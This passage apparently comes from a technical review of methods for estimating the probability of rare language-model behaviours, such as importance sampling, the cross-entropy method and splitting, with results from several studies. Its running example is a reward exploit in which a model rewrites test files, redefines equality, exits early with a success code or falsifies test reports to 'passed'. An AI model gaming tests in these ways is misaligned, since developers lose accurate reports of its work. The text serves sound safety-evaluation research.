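Each training step draws 128 outputs from the current proposal, holds their tokens fixed and updates the weights using the gradient of this objective. At each token position, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary rather than only for the token drawn. Its average over the proposal's outputs equals the KL divergence of the proposal from the base model.

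The KL divergence is easier to measure than the chi-squared divergence in the variance formula, because it depends mostly on outputs that the proposal does produce. The largest contributions to the chi-squared divergence come from outputs that the proposal almost never produces, and a batch of 128 usually contains none of them. Penalizing the KL divergence discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few forms of the event, but it cannot restore a form that the surrogate neglects.

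The right strength for the penalty, λ, changes during training. If it is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few forms of the event and the estimates come out far too low. If it is too large, many batches contain no events at all. The method adjusts λ using the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

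While fewer than 10% of the outputs in a batch are events, the method computes the effective sample size from all outputs, with a target of 0.5% of the batch size. Once events make up at least 10%, it uses only the events, with a target of 10% of their number. The method raises λ when the effective sample size is below its target and lowers λ when it is above.

The two-route example shows that the effective sample size can be high even when the sample misses an important route. Ten exploits by route B and one by route A have an effective sample size of 1.2 out of 11. Without the route A exploit, the effective sample size is a perfect 10 out of 10, but the estimate is ten times too low. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the effective sample size as coarse feedback for training, not as proof of coverage.

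### How well Iterative Unalignment works

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In 246 of the events, one particular token had to appear. Another 63 required a simple classifier to rate the text as profane, and ten required three particular tokens.

The token events were chosen because their probabilities can be verified independently, down to 10^-9. The check was to sample ordinary outputs from the base model and, in each one, add up the target token's probability at every step up to and including its first appearance. The expected value of this sum is exactly p, the probability that the token appears, and even outputs without the token contribute to the estimate. With about a million outputs, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 ×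 10^-9.

For each event, they measured how many samples an estimator needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 3/p samples for an event with probability p, because an estimate of zero counts as a failure. The single-token rows below show geometric means over ten events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7. The last column compares total computing time, including time spent training the proposal.

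| Event, GPT-2 Small | Samples, Iterative Unalignment | Samples, plain sampling | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token output | 349 | 8.7 × 10^7 | 1,750× |
| One token, 30-token output | 255 | 7.7 × 10^7 | 1,660× |
| One token, 50-token output | 1,103 | 9.2 × 10^7 | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order, p = 1.25 × 10^-6 | 1,152 | 2.4 × 10^6 | 35× |
| The same three in any order, p = 3.7 × 10^-6 | 4,096 | 8.0 × 10^5 | 11× |

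Training takes 38,400 outputs per event, far more than the estimate itself requires. At 50 tokens, the whole procedure took about 37 minutes of GPU time, compared with 25 days for plain sampling. For common events, training takes more computing time than it saves. For an ordered sequence with a probability of 0.26%, Iterative Unalignment took about 60 times as much computing time as plain sampling.

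The gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens, partly because these events were less rare. When the tokens could come in any order, the proposal had to cover all six orders, and it needed more samples than for a fixed order even though the event was three times as likely. Gemma-2 was also harder than GPT-2 Small. For single tokens in ten-token outputs, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples and GPT-2 Small needed 349.

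Yang and colleagues also used their objective to train steering vectors instead of weights. On single-token events at 50 tokens, these proposals gave smaller gains than the weight-trained ones, and the gains shrank faster as the accuracy requirement tightened. This suggests changing the weights gives the proposal useful flexibility. The comparison is at most indirect evidence about Angell and colleagues' method, which Yang and colleagues left out because it needs examples of the event.

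An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough for the KL limit. But the test events were unusually favourable, because the surrogate for a token event is almost identical to the event. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for the token "connect" and applied it to related events. The errors grew when other tokens also counted as the event and when the event required additional tokens.

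### What each method needs for the running example

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Contrasting examples for the steering vector, and some events for tuning | None |
| Surrogate | Not needed | A differentiable score for the event or a necessary condition |
| Access | The model's internal activations | The model's weights and their gradients |
| Training | None, apart from choosing the settings | 38,400 outputs per event |
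| Rarest events with a reliable reference | About 10^-4 | About 10^-9 |

Researchers outside a company usually cannot apply either method to its closed models. Angell and colleagues suggest developing proposals that only require starting the model's answer and reading its output probabilities. EleutherAI's proposal, which prefills reasoning about an exploit, meets this requirement. For models that reason before answering, the weight must include the reasoning tokens even if the judge assesses only the final answer. Angell and colleagues describe this extension but tested only models that don't reason first.

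In the running example, a developer who has never seen the model rewrite a test file would need a surrogate. Rewriting the file usually requires a command that names it and opens it for writing, so the surrogate could be the average log-probability of the tokens that begin such a command. Honest answers may contain similar commands, for instance to save results, but the exact test would reject these answers, so they would only waste some samples.

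The greater danger is a form of the exploit that the surrogate doesn't cover. For example, a program could find the test file by searching the folder, without naming it. If the developer counts other exploits, the surrogate must cover those too. The coding environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* allow three: redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds, exiting with a success code before the tests check anything, and altering the test report to read "passed". The first two don't touch a test file. A surrogate like the one for token events should work almost unchanged for the simplest exploits, such as one in EleutherAI's collection of 26 types that consists of inserting a particular string.

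Broadening the definition of E after building the proposal causes the same problem. Liu and colleagues built a steering proposal for stories above a toxicity threshold, then reused its samples for lower thresholds. The estimate was off by 3% at the original threshold, but 58% too low at the lowest one, where the event was almost seven times as likely. The ideal proposal for the original event would do even worse, since it gives zero probability to every newly included output.

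One remedy is to build a separate proposal for each known route, estimate each route's probability and add the results, counting only once any output that uses two routes. In the two-route example, suppose one proposal takes route A half the time and another takes route B half the time. With 50 samples from each, the relative error of the total is about 13%, compared with 39% for 100 samples from the single proposal that favoured route B.

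## The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in rounds. Each round samples from the current proposal, keeps the highest-scoring outputs and refits the proposal to them, so the event becomes more common with each round. Reuven Rubinstein developed the method in the late 1990s from an earlier algorithm for rare events in complex networks (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*). With large language models, it has worked for choosing a few settings of a steered model, but attempts to fit a model's weights with it have worked poorly.

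### The algorithm

The method needs a score S(y) that rises as an output gets closer to the event, which occurs when the score reaches a threshold γ. It also needs a family of proposals $g_v$, where v stands for the numbers that can be adjusted. The steps are:

1. Start with the base model as the proposal.
2. Sample outputs from the current proposal and score them.
3. Set a temporary threshold that the top-scoring share of the outputs reaches. The share is typically 1% to 10%. If the temporary threshold would exceed γ, use γ.
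4. Refit the proposal to the outputs that reach the threshold, called the *elites*, by choosing the v that maximizes $\sum_{\text{elites}} w(y_i) \ln g_v(y_i)$. Here w is the importance weight for the current proposal.
5. If the threshold is still below γ, return to step 2. Otherwise, draw fresh outputs from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The temporary thresholds provide data for refitting the proposal in the early rounds. If the event has a probability of 10^-9, a first sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly contain no example of it to fit. Step 5 uses a fresh sample because the estimator is unbiased only if the proposal doesn't depend on the outputs used in the estimate.

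### What each refit minimizes

For a temporary threshold $\gamma_t$, the ideal proposal g\* is the base model conditioned on reaching that threshold. The refit looks for the member of the family closest to it in KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g^* \,\|\, g_v) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g^*}[\ln g^*(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g^*}[\ln g_v(y)]$$

Only the second term depends on v, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of $\ln g_v$ over outputs from g\*. The negative of that average is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Nobody can sample from g\* directly, but importance weights turn the average into one over the current proposal $g_{\text{old}}$:

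$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g^*}[\ln g_v(y)] = \frac{1}{p_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g_{\text{old}}}\left[w(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{S(y) \ge \gamma_t\}\,\ln g_v(y)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the base model's unknown probability of reaching the threshold. It multiplies every candidate's value by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which v is best. Replacing the expectation with a sum over sampled outputs gives step 4.

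De Boer and colleagues prefer minimizing the KL divergence to the more obvious target, the variance of the final estimate, because minimizing variance generally takes complicated numerical optimization, while the KL refit often has a simple formula.

This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the penalty in Iterative Unalignment. It is large when the proposal gives very little probability to outputs that are common under g\*, which are the outputs that get huge importance weights. But the sum in step 4 contains only outputs that the current proposal has produced, so it cannot penalize a proposal for neglecting a form of the event that has never appeared in a sample.

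### A ten-token example

Suppose an output has ten tokens, each independently "bad" with probability 0.05. The event is that at least eight are bad, which has probability 1.6 × 10^-9. The score is the number of bad tokens, and the proposals keep the tokens independent but change the probability that each is bad to v. Setting the derivative of the sum in step 4 to zero gives the best v, which is the weighted average, over the elites, of the fraction of tokens that are bad.

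The table shows the rounds for a top share of 10%. It uses exact probabilities instead of samples, so it has no sampling noise.

| Round | Threshold | Outputs that reach it | Fitted v | Event rate after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40.1% | 0.125 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 3 | 11.9% | 0.310 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 16.7% | 0.504 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 17.9% | 0.702 | 38.8% |
| 5 | 8 | 38.8% | 0.801 | 68.1% |

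The first threshold keeps 40% of outputs because a threshold of two would keep only 8.6%, less than the required share. The final v is close to 0.80 because 98.8% of the base model's events have exactly eight bad tokens.

With the final proposal, about 220 outputs give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need about 6 × 10^10. The proposal is still not ideal, because more than half of the events it produces have nine or ten bad tokens, and these events have tiny weights. No proposal with independent tokens could avoid this.

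Estimating a probability requires the weights in step 4. A version of the method without them is meant for optimization, where the aim is to find the highest-scoring output. De Boer and colleagues observed that this version often ends up putting all its probability on one output. In the example, the threshold would rise to ten and v would reach 1. Every output would then have ten bad tokens, and the estimate would be 0.05^10, or about 10^-13. That is 16,000 times too low, but the estimated error would be zero because every sample would have the same weight.

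A fit to a small sample can fail in a similar way. Suppose each position has its own probability of a bad token, and none of the elites in one round has a bad third token. The fitted probability for that position is then zero, and no later round can raise it. To prevent this, de Boer and colleagues suggest moving only part of the way from the old values to the new ones. They found that giving the new values a weight between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best.

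### Few parameters and many

The method performs very well when there are few parameters to fit. In one example from the tutorial, a network has five links of random length, and the task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route across it is longer than 2. The method fitted the five mean lengths in five rounds of 1,000 samples each. It multiplied four of them by between 2 and 7 but barely changed the fifth, which evidently has little effect on the probability. A final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10^-5 with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 10^8 samples for the same precision and took about 2,000 times as long.

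The method's results get worse when it has more parameters to fit. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn tried a larger version of the ten-token problem. It had 80 yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.1, and they estimated the probability that at least 48 were "yes". In each round, the method drew 10,000 samples and used the top 1% to fit a separate probability for each variable. A typical estimate was 3 × 10^-28, while the true value is 8.1 × 10^-28.

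The estimated relative error was 30%, so the true value lay more than five standard errors away. The best fit would have set all 80 probabilities to 0.6, but the fitted values varied widely because each round had only about 100 elites. When Kroese and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from an approximation of the ideal proposal and fitted the probabilities to those, their estimate was 7.96 × 10^-28. The family of proposals was therefore adequate, and the fitting caused the errors. Kroese and colleagues report that drawing ten times as many samples per round improves the fit considerably, but that the method becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows.

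### Choosing the settings of a steered model

Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting very few numbers. Once they have the steering direction, they choose only three settings for harmful requests: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. For sycophancy and hallucination, they also choose which layer to steer.

Their procedure has a single round and no rising threshold. They define a grid of possible settings and draw a pool of answers to 10% of the requests, picking settings at random for each answer. A judge marks the harmful ones. For each candidate setting φ, they then compute

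$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i)\,\ln g_\phi(y_i),$$

where w compares the base model with the random mixture of settings that produced the pool. The setting with the lowest value becomes the proposal for every request. Scoring a candidate takes one pass of the steered model over each answer in the pool and no new sampling, so it is cheap to compare many settings.

To check the choice, they compared estimates from 500 samples with counts from 10,000 base-model answers. On all five models, the chosen setting had a lower mean squared error than settings with other steering strengths. This is good evidence that the objective balances producing harmful answers against keeping the weights stable.

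Mean squared error is less informative about rare events because it depends mostly on the common ones. If a request has a harm probability of 0.1, an estimate that is off by half adds 0.0025 to the squared error. If the probability is 10^-4, an estimate of zero adds only 10^-8. The objective may have the same bias. Leaving out the factor 1/p makes no difference for a single request, but a plain sum over many requests weights each one in proportion to its harm probability. The chosen setting could then suit requests that the model often answers harmfully and fit the rarest cases poorly.

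### Fitting model weights and steering vectors

Yang and colleagues tried to learn the whole proposal with the cross-entropy method. They used it as a baseline for their own method, Iterative Unalignment, so they had less reason to get the best results from it. For the token events, both methods used the average log-probability of the target token as the score.

The first version followed the classical algorithm, with importance weights. It changed the weights of GPT-2 Small through LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Each of 300 rounds drew 128 ten-token outputs, kept the top 15% and took one gradient step towards them. The researchers then drew 64,000 outputs from each final proposal and counted those that contained the target token:

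| Target token | Base probability | Hits expected from the base model | Hits from the proposal | Amplification | Event rate with Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 39 | 64 | 1.6× | 62% |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4× | 17% |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0.1 | 1 | 8.8× | 31% |

Only the first row is convincing evidence of any amplification. The 8.8 in the last row comes from a single hit, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 49. The weighted version also failed with steering vectors. For a token with a probability of 2.8 × 10^-9 in 30-token outputs, training produced no hits in 45,056 outputs when it steered the activations, and none in 98,304 when it added a vector to the model's token scores.

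These results come from one training run per event, and each round used a single gradient step rather than the full refit in step 4. Larger samples or more steps might have helped, but the gap between the last two columns is so wide that ordinary tuning seems unlikely to close it.

Without the importance weights, the LoRA proposals instead concentrated on the elite sequences they had already been trained on, and the estimates were far too low.

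The version that worked best searched over steering vectors, and it also left importance weights out of the refit. Each round drew 128 random vectors around the current average and generated one output with each. It then moved the average halfway towards the mean of the 30% of vectors whose outputs scored highest. The final estimate still used exact importance weights, so dropping them from the search did not bias it.

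On ten-token outputs, this search gave substantial gains over plain sampling at some accuracy levels, even after counting training. On 50-token outputs, it gave no measurable gain for events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, and for profane texts it needed more samples than plain sampling. The steering vectors that Yang and colleagues trained with gradients gave gains on the 50-token events, which suggests that the search was the main problem.

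### Why the elites teach so little

In the ten-token example, an output with three bad tokens is a partial success, and refitting to it makes bad tokens more common. But an output that lacks the token "iminary" is not even a partial success. At the base rate, there would be about a 7% chance that the token appeared even once in the 38,400 outputs used in training. The early elites are therefore ordinary texts in which the token would have been slightly more likely than usual.

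Fitting the model to such texts can even make the event less likely. Maximum likelihood raises the probability of the tokens in the elites, which lowers the probability of absent tokens because the probabilities at each position add up to one. The target can become more likely only indirectly, if the model learns to write passages that the target might plausibly follow. Iterative Unalignment avoids this problem by following the gradient of the target's log-probability.

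The number of elites is also small compared with the number of parameters to fit. De Boer and colleagues advise using more samples than parameters, and for some problems suggest five to ten times as many. The LoRA runs kept about 19 sequences per round, while a LoRA adapter of the size used has 24,576 parameters for a single 768 × 768 matrix. Neural networks often learn well from fewer examples than they have parameters, so the rule isn't a strict limit. But a model this flexible can raise the likelihood of 19 sequences by memorizing them, which is consistent with what happened in the unweighted runs. The steering vectors for GPT-2 Small have 768 parameters when added to the activations and 50,257 when added to the token scores. The search scored each candidate vector on only one random output.

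Rewriting a test file resembles producing "iminary" more than collecting bad tokens, because most failed attempts at a problem contain no part of the exploit. A natural score for a partly written answer would be the probability that it ends in an exploit. Computing that score would mean solving the original problem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it equals p before the first token is written.

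A few settings can still be tuned if some proposal already produces the exploit. Suppose steering raises the exploit rate in the running example from 10^-6 to 1%. A pool of 10,000 answers would then contain about 100 exploits, which is probably enough to tune three settings. If steering raises the rate only to 10^-5, the pool has about a 90% chance of containing no exploits. In that case, every candidate setting would score exactly zero, so the scores would give no basis for choosing between them.

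## Splitting a rare exploit into likelier stages

Splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. It leaves the base model unchanged, copies the samples that have come closest to the exploit, and continues from the copies. This can vastly reduce the computation needed when there is a good measure of how close a sample is to the exploit. Such a measure is rarely available for a half-written answer, and researchers have so far found only small gains on generated text.

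### The product of conditional probabilities

Suppose a score s(y) rises as an output gets closer to the exploit, which occurs when the score reaches τ. For any rising series of thresholds that starts at L₀ = −∞ and ends at $L_K$ = τ,

$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting, even when the product is tiny. Parulekar and Liu describe the adaptive version, in which the algorithm chooses the thresholds as it runs:

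1. Draw a population of samples and score them.
2. Set the next threshold from the scores, for example at the level that the top tenth reach, and record the share that reach it.
3. Discard the samples below the threshold and copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size.
4. Change the copies at random without letting any of them fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches τ, then multiply the recorded shares.

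The cross-entropy method also raises a threshold in rounds, but it refits a proposal distribution to the survivors, while splitting uses them only as starting points for new samples.

An exploit with p = 10^-6 takes six stages of probability 0.1. With n independent samples at each stage, the squared relative errors of the stages approximately add up:

$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}$$

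With n = 1,000 samples per stage, the squared relative error is 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling with the same total of 6,000 samples has a relative error of about 1,300%, and would need 18.5 million samples to reach 23%.

The advantage grows as the exploit gets rarer. For a relative error of 10%, the formula gives about 32,000 samples at p = 10^-6 and 73,000 at p = 10^-9, while plain sampling needs 10^8 and 10^11.

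Real runs do worse because copies resemble each other. If step 4 left the copies unchanged, none could exceed a threshold that its original didn't, and all six stages would give no more information than the first 1,000 samples. To make the copies differ, algorithms usually apply Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes a small random change to each copy and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the original distribution above the threshold. Larger changes would make the copies less similar, but they often push a copy back below the threshold. If 1,000 correlated samples give only as much information as 250 independent ones in each of the last five stages, the relative error in the example rises from 23% to 43%.

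Copying can also eliminate whole types of exploit. In the two-route example, replacing the whole test file accounts for 90% of p and editing single lines for 10%. If the score rises earlier for single-line edits, all the survivors of the first stages may be on that route. The run would then usually estimate p at about 10^-7, a tenth of its true value.

### Measuring progress in a half-written answer

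Making copies differ is simple with a language model. An algorithm can pause generation partway, copy the promising beginnings and have the base model sample a separate continuation for each copy.

Suppose one answer in 100 names the test file, one in 100 of those opens it for writing, and one in 100 of those then rewrites the tests. Three stages with 2,000 independent samples each would estimate p = 10^-6 to within about 39%. Splitting doesn't help if every answer instead has 200 tokens of ordinary code and then a one-in-a-million chance of starting the edit. All the beginnings are equally promising until that point, so there are no better ones to copy, and the stage that contains the edit still has a probability of 10^-6.

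The ideal measure of a partial answer's progress is the probability ψ that it will end in an exploit. Computing ψ would mean solving the original problem, so a practical method needs a substitute. A grader is a poor substitute because a half-written program cannot pass the tests, so nearly every partial answer would score zero.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting that remains correct on average even when the measure of progress is bad. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. The method maintains N partial answers, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one. At the start, each answer is empty and has a weight of 1/N. The method then repeats three steps at a series of checkpoints:

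- **Extend.** The base model continues every partial answer to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
- **Sort.** The algorithm puts the partial answers into bins, ideally so that answers in the same bin have a similar chance of ending in the event.
- **Resample.** Each occupied bin receives a set number of places. The algorithm fills them by drawing answers from that bin with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among them.

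Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of places. So a bin that had few answers now has many copies with small weights, while a crowded bin loses some answers and the rest carry more weight. After the last step, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that belong to the event.

In an example with 1,000 partial answers to the coding problem, 990 look ordinary and ten look promising because they name the test file. Each of the two bins receives 500 places, so each ordinary answer now has a weight of 0.00198 and each promising one a weight of 0.00002. If promising answers end in an exploit once in 10,000 times and ordinary ones never do, the exploit probability p is 10^-6. Plain sampling of 1,000 answers would find an exploit in one run out of 1,000. After one round of copying, about one run in 20 finds one, and further checkpoints can raise that share.

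The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Before the first token, the sum of weight times ψ over all the partial answers equals p. Extending the answers doesn't change the sum's expected value, because the average of ψ over an answer's possible continuations equals ψ for that answer. Resampling doesn't change it either. If a bin has total weight W and n places, an answer with weight w fills nw/W of them on average, and each copy weighs W/n, so the copies' expected total weight is w. When the answers are complete, ψ is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, so the sum is the estimate, and its expected value is still p. The bins and the number of places can depend on anything that has happened earlier in the run, provided that every occupied bin keeps at least one place.

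Bins do affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that one round of resampling adds

$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b,$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of ψ among the answers in bin b. If all the answers in each bin have the same ψ, resampling adds no variance. The measure of progress therefore doesn't need to estimate ψ accurately, as long as it groups answers with similar values.

Uninformative bins reduce accuracy because they give places to answers that are no more promising than the rest. If a researcher puts a random 1% of answers in a separate bin and gives that bin half the places, that checkpoint's contribution to the variance nearly doubles. When bins share the places equally, doubling the number of bins improves accuracy only if the sum of each bin's squared probability times its variance falls by more than half.

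### The toxic-story test

Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of bins on the same toxic-story event used to test the steered proposal, again with 14,336 samples per run. The model was TinyStories-33M, which writes children's stories, and a classifier scored each story's toxicity. The reference probability, 1.24 × 10^-5, came from about a million plain samples.

Toxicity-score bins group partial stories by how toxic they already are. Hidden-state bins group them by the model's internal activations, which can contain information about what the model will write. The hidden-state runs switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint, when there was enough text for the score to be useful. The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same variance as one weighted-ensemble sample. The last row gives the theoretical prediction for plain sampling at the reference probability.

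| Bins | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states: layer 4, average over tokens | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.00 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Hidden states: layers 3 and 4, latest token | 1.25 × 10^-5 | 2.07 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Hidden states: layer 3, latest token | 1.19 × 10^-5 | 2.93 × 10^-5 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10^-5 | 4.79 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
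| Random | 2.14 × 10^-5 | 7.00 × 10^-5 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Plain sampling (expected) | 1.24 × 10^-5 | 2.94 × 10^-5 | 84% | 1 |

With the best bins, almost every run found toxic stories, whereas most runs of plain sampling would find none. But the variance fell only by half, and the standard deviation was still about one and a half times the mean, so the estimate from a single run could easily be several times too high or too low. With toxicity-score bins, 97% of the final stories were toxic, but the estimates were less accurate than those from plain sampling. Binning by score probably kept too few of the innocent-looking beginnings that later turned toxic, so the few that survived carried large weights.

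The gain of two is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 40 runs, but the fractions of estimates equal to zero are consistent with 34. With that many runs, the gain could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.3 even if the estimates were normally distributed, and their skew widens the range further. The table also shows configurations selected from a larger set, which tends to make the best ones look better than they are.

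The mean estimates are within 1% and 4% of the reference, but this agreement is partly luck and isn't strong evidence of accuracy. The reference is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its 95% interval runs from about 7 × 10^-6 to 2 × 10^-5.

Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 22,000 samples if the formula for independent stages applied here, but at a gain of 2.16 it takes about 3.7 million. Correlated copies and a weak measure of progress remove nearly all of the theoretical advantage.

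### Tests on larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful requests and concluded that the method works across model sizes. The table shows the Llama results for the three categories on which they also tested steering, again averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples. The last column is the error that the average of five plain-sampling runs would typically have.

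| Category | Rate from counting | Estimate, hidden-state bins | Error, hidden-state bins | Error, score bins | Typical error, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 14% | 32% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 16% | 46% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 26% | 61% | 28% |

Hidden-state bins were more accurate than the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues in all three categories, but these results don't show an advantage over plain sampling. The events were also common enough that splitting could improve little. At a rate of 2.59%, 1,024 plain samples already contain about 27 harmful answers.

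The comparison with proposals also depends on the small budget. The proposal methods used 768 of their 1,024 samples for training, which left 256 for the estimate. For disinformation, the steered model's estimate was based on about six harmful answers per run. A developer who planned to make many estimates with the same proposal could train it once and reuse it. Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't require this training, and Liu and colleagues found that it took less time in their tests.

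### Reusing samples for a wider event

Weighted ensemble sampling is most clearly useful when a researcher changes the definition of the event after the run. The proof that its estimates are unbiased holds for any bins, including bins designed for a different event. The same weighted answers therefore give an unbiased estimate for the new definition, provided the researcher didn't choose it by looking at those answers.

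Liu and colleagues tested this with a story about a rhinoceros. They ran the method for a toxicity threshold of 5, then reused the stories for thresholds of 4.5, 4 and 3:

| Threshold | Reference probability | Error, hidden-state bins | Error, score bins | Error, steered proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10^-5 | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10^-5 | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10^-4 | 1% | 4% | 36% |
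| 3 | 2.89 × 10^-4 | 1% | 14% | 58% |

Liu and colleagues also derive a minimum error for a reused proposal. If a share ρ of the widened event's probability is new, and the old proposal produces the new part with probability η, the squared relative error with N samples is at least (ρ²/η − 1)/N. At a threshold of 3, about 85% of the event's probability is new. If the proposal produced the new part in only 0.1% of samples, reaching a 10% relative error would take at least 72,000 samples.

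Being able to reuse an old run is useful for reward exploits because developers often discover new types after they have written their detectors. The estimate is unbiased, but the old run may still not contain the new type. Lowering a toxicity threshold adds more common stories that resemble the original event, whereas a newly discovered exploit with a probability of 10^-6 may have nothing in common with the old ones. A reused run would then usually give an estimate of zero.

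### Learning what counts as progress

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with a measure of progress based on distances in a model's learned representations. In a test on errors in recognizing handwritten digits, where plain sampling provided the true rate, its estimates had a mean absolute error 400 to 500 times lower than those from traditional splitting with tuned settings.

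Wang and colleagues then studied ordinary traffic mixed with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A measure built from the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B gave a mean relative error of 2.6% when at least one prompt in 1,000 was adversarial. The reference values had an average uncertainty of about 28%, so the test cannot confirm an error as small as 2.6%. They also derive an upper limit on the probability, which holds with high confidence even if the run stops early.

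A learned measure can also guide the choice of each token. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains twist functions, which steer partial answers towards a property of the finished text. Yang and colleagues point out that training these functions directly on a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which may be too rare to collect. In Liu and colleagues' test on illegal goods, 768 training samples would contain about two harmful answers on average, and the twisted sampler produced none during estimation.

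Stages offer a way around this, because answers that reach one threshold can be used to train towards the next. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) combines stages with twist functions. Liu and colleagues class it as a method that learns a proposal, so samples reused for a wider event may miss the part that was added.

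### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations instead of its text. They estimate the probability that a chosen token is the model's top choice after a random input, a task introduced by Wu and Hilton. Their score is the chosen token's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. This solves the problem of measuring progress, because the score shows how far the token is from being the top choice on any input.

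The method collects ordinary activations from just before the model computes its logits and transforms them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then fits a heavy-tailed distribution to them and runs adaptive splitting on vectors drawn from that distribution. To make the copied vectors differ, it moves each one a short random distance, biased towards typical activations, and rejects any move that falls below the current threshold. Working with vectors avoids searching through an enormous number of discrete texts.

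Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input text. The 256 target tokens for each had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which earlier researchers had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling over input texts often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An older activation method never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate. Splitting had less overall bias than the activation method, but its errors varied more from token to token.

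Which method is better depends on whether underestimates matter more than overestimates. When the researchers penalized both equally on a logarithmic scale, splitting had a lower error at all three model sizes. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it usually overestimated. The heavier penalty suits calculating a KL limit, for which overestimating p is the safer error.

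Splitting's theoretical guarantee holds only for the fitted distribution, not for the model's real activations. On hexadecimal text, splitting badly underestimated some probabilities, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails rather than to too few random moves. More samples would not correct an error caused by a poor fit. A reward exploit also consists of many tokens that the model samples one after another, so the method would need a substantial extension to estimate p for a whole answer.

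### Splitting over prompts for closed models

Splitting can also work without access to the tested model's activations or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RARETRAP, which splits over prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses the token embeddings of a small surrogate model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The tested model answers the prompt, and RARETRAP scores the answer. To vary a copied prompt, RARETRAP changes the underlying numbers slightly and keeps the new version only if the answer's score still reaches the threshold.

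The two test behaviours were extremely long answers and repetitive ones. Length is a convenient measure of progress because an answer of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. One tenth of the samples at each of the first three stages reached the threshold, as did 33.5% at the last, so the estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^-4.

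That run took 3,700 model calls. With the same number of calls, plain sampling would find about one such answer on average, for a relative error of 90%. Splitting would have an error of about 17% if all the samples in each stage were independent. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an estimated 1.3% chance of reaching 20,000 tokens. In nearly all of its answers that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole budget, leaving no visible text.

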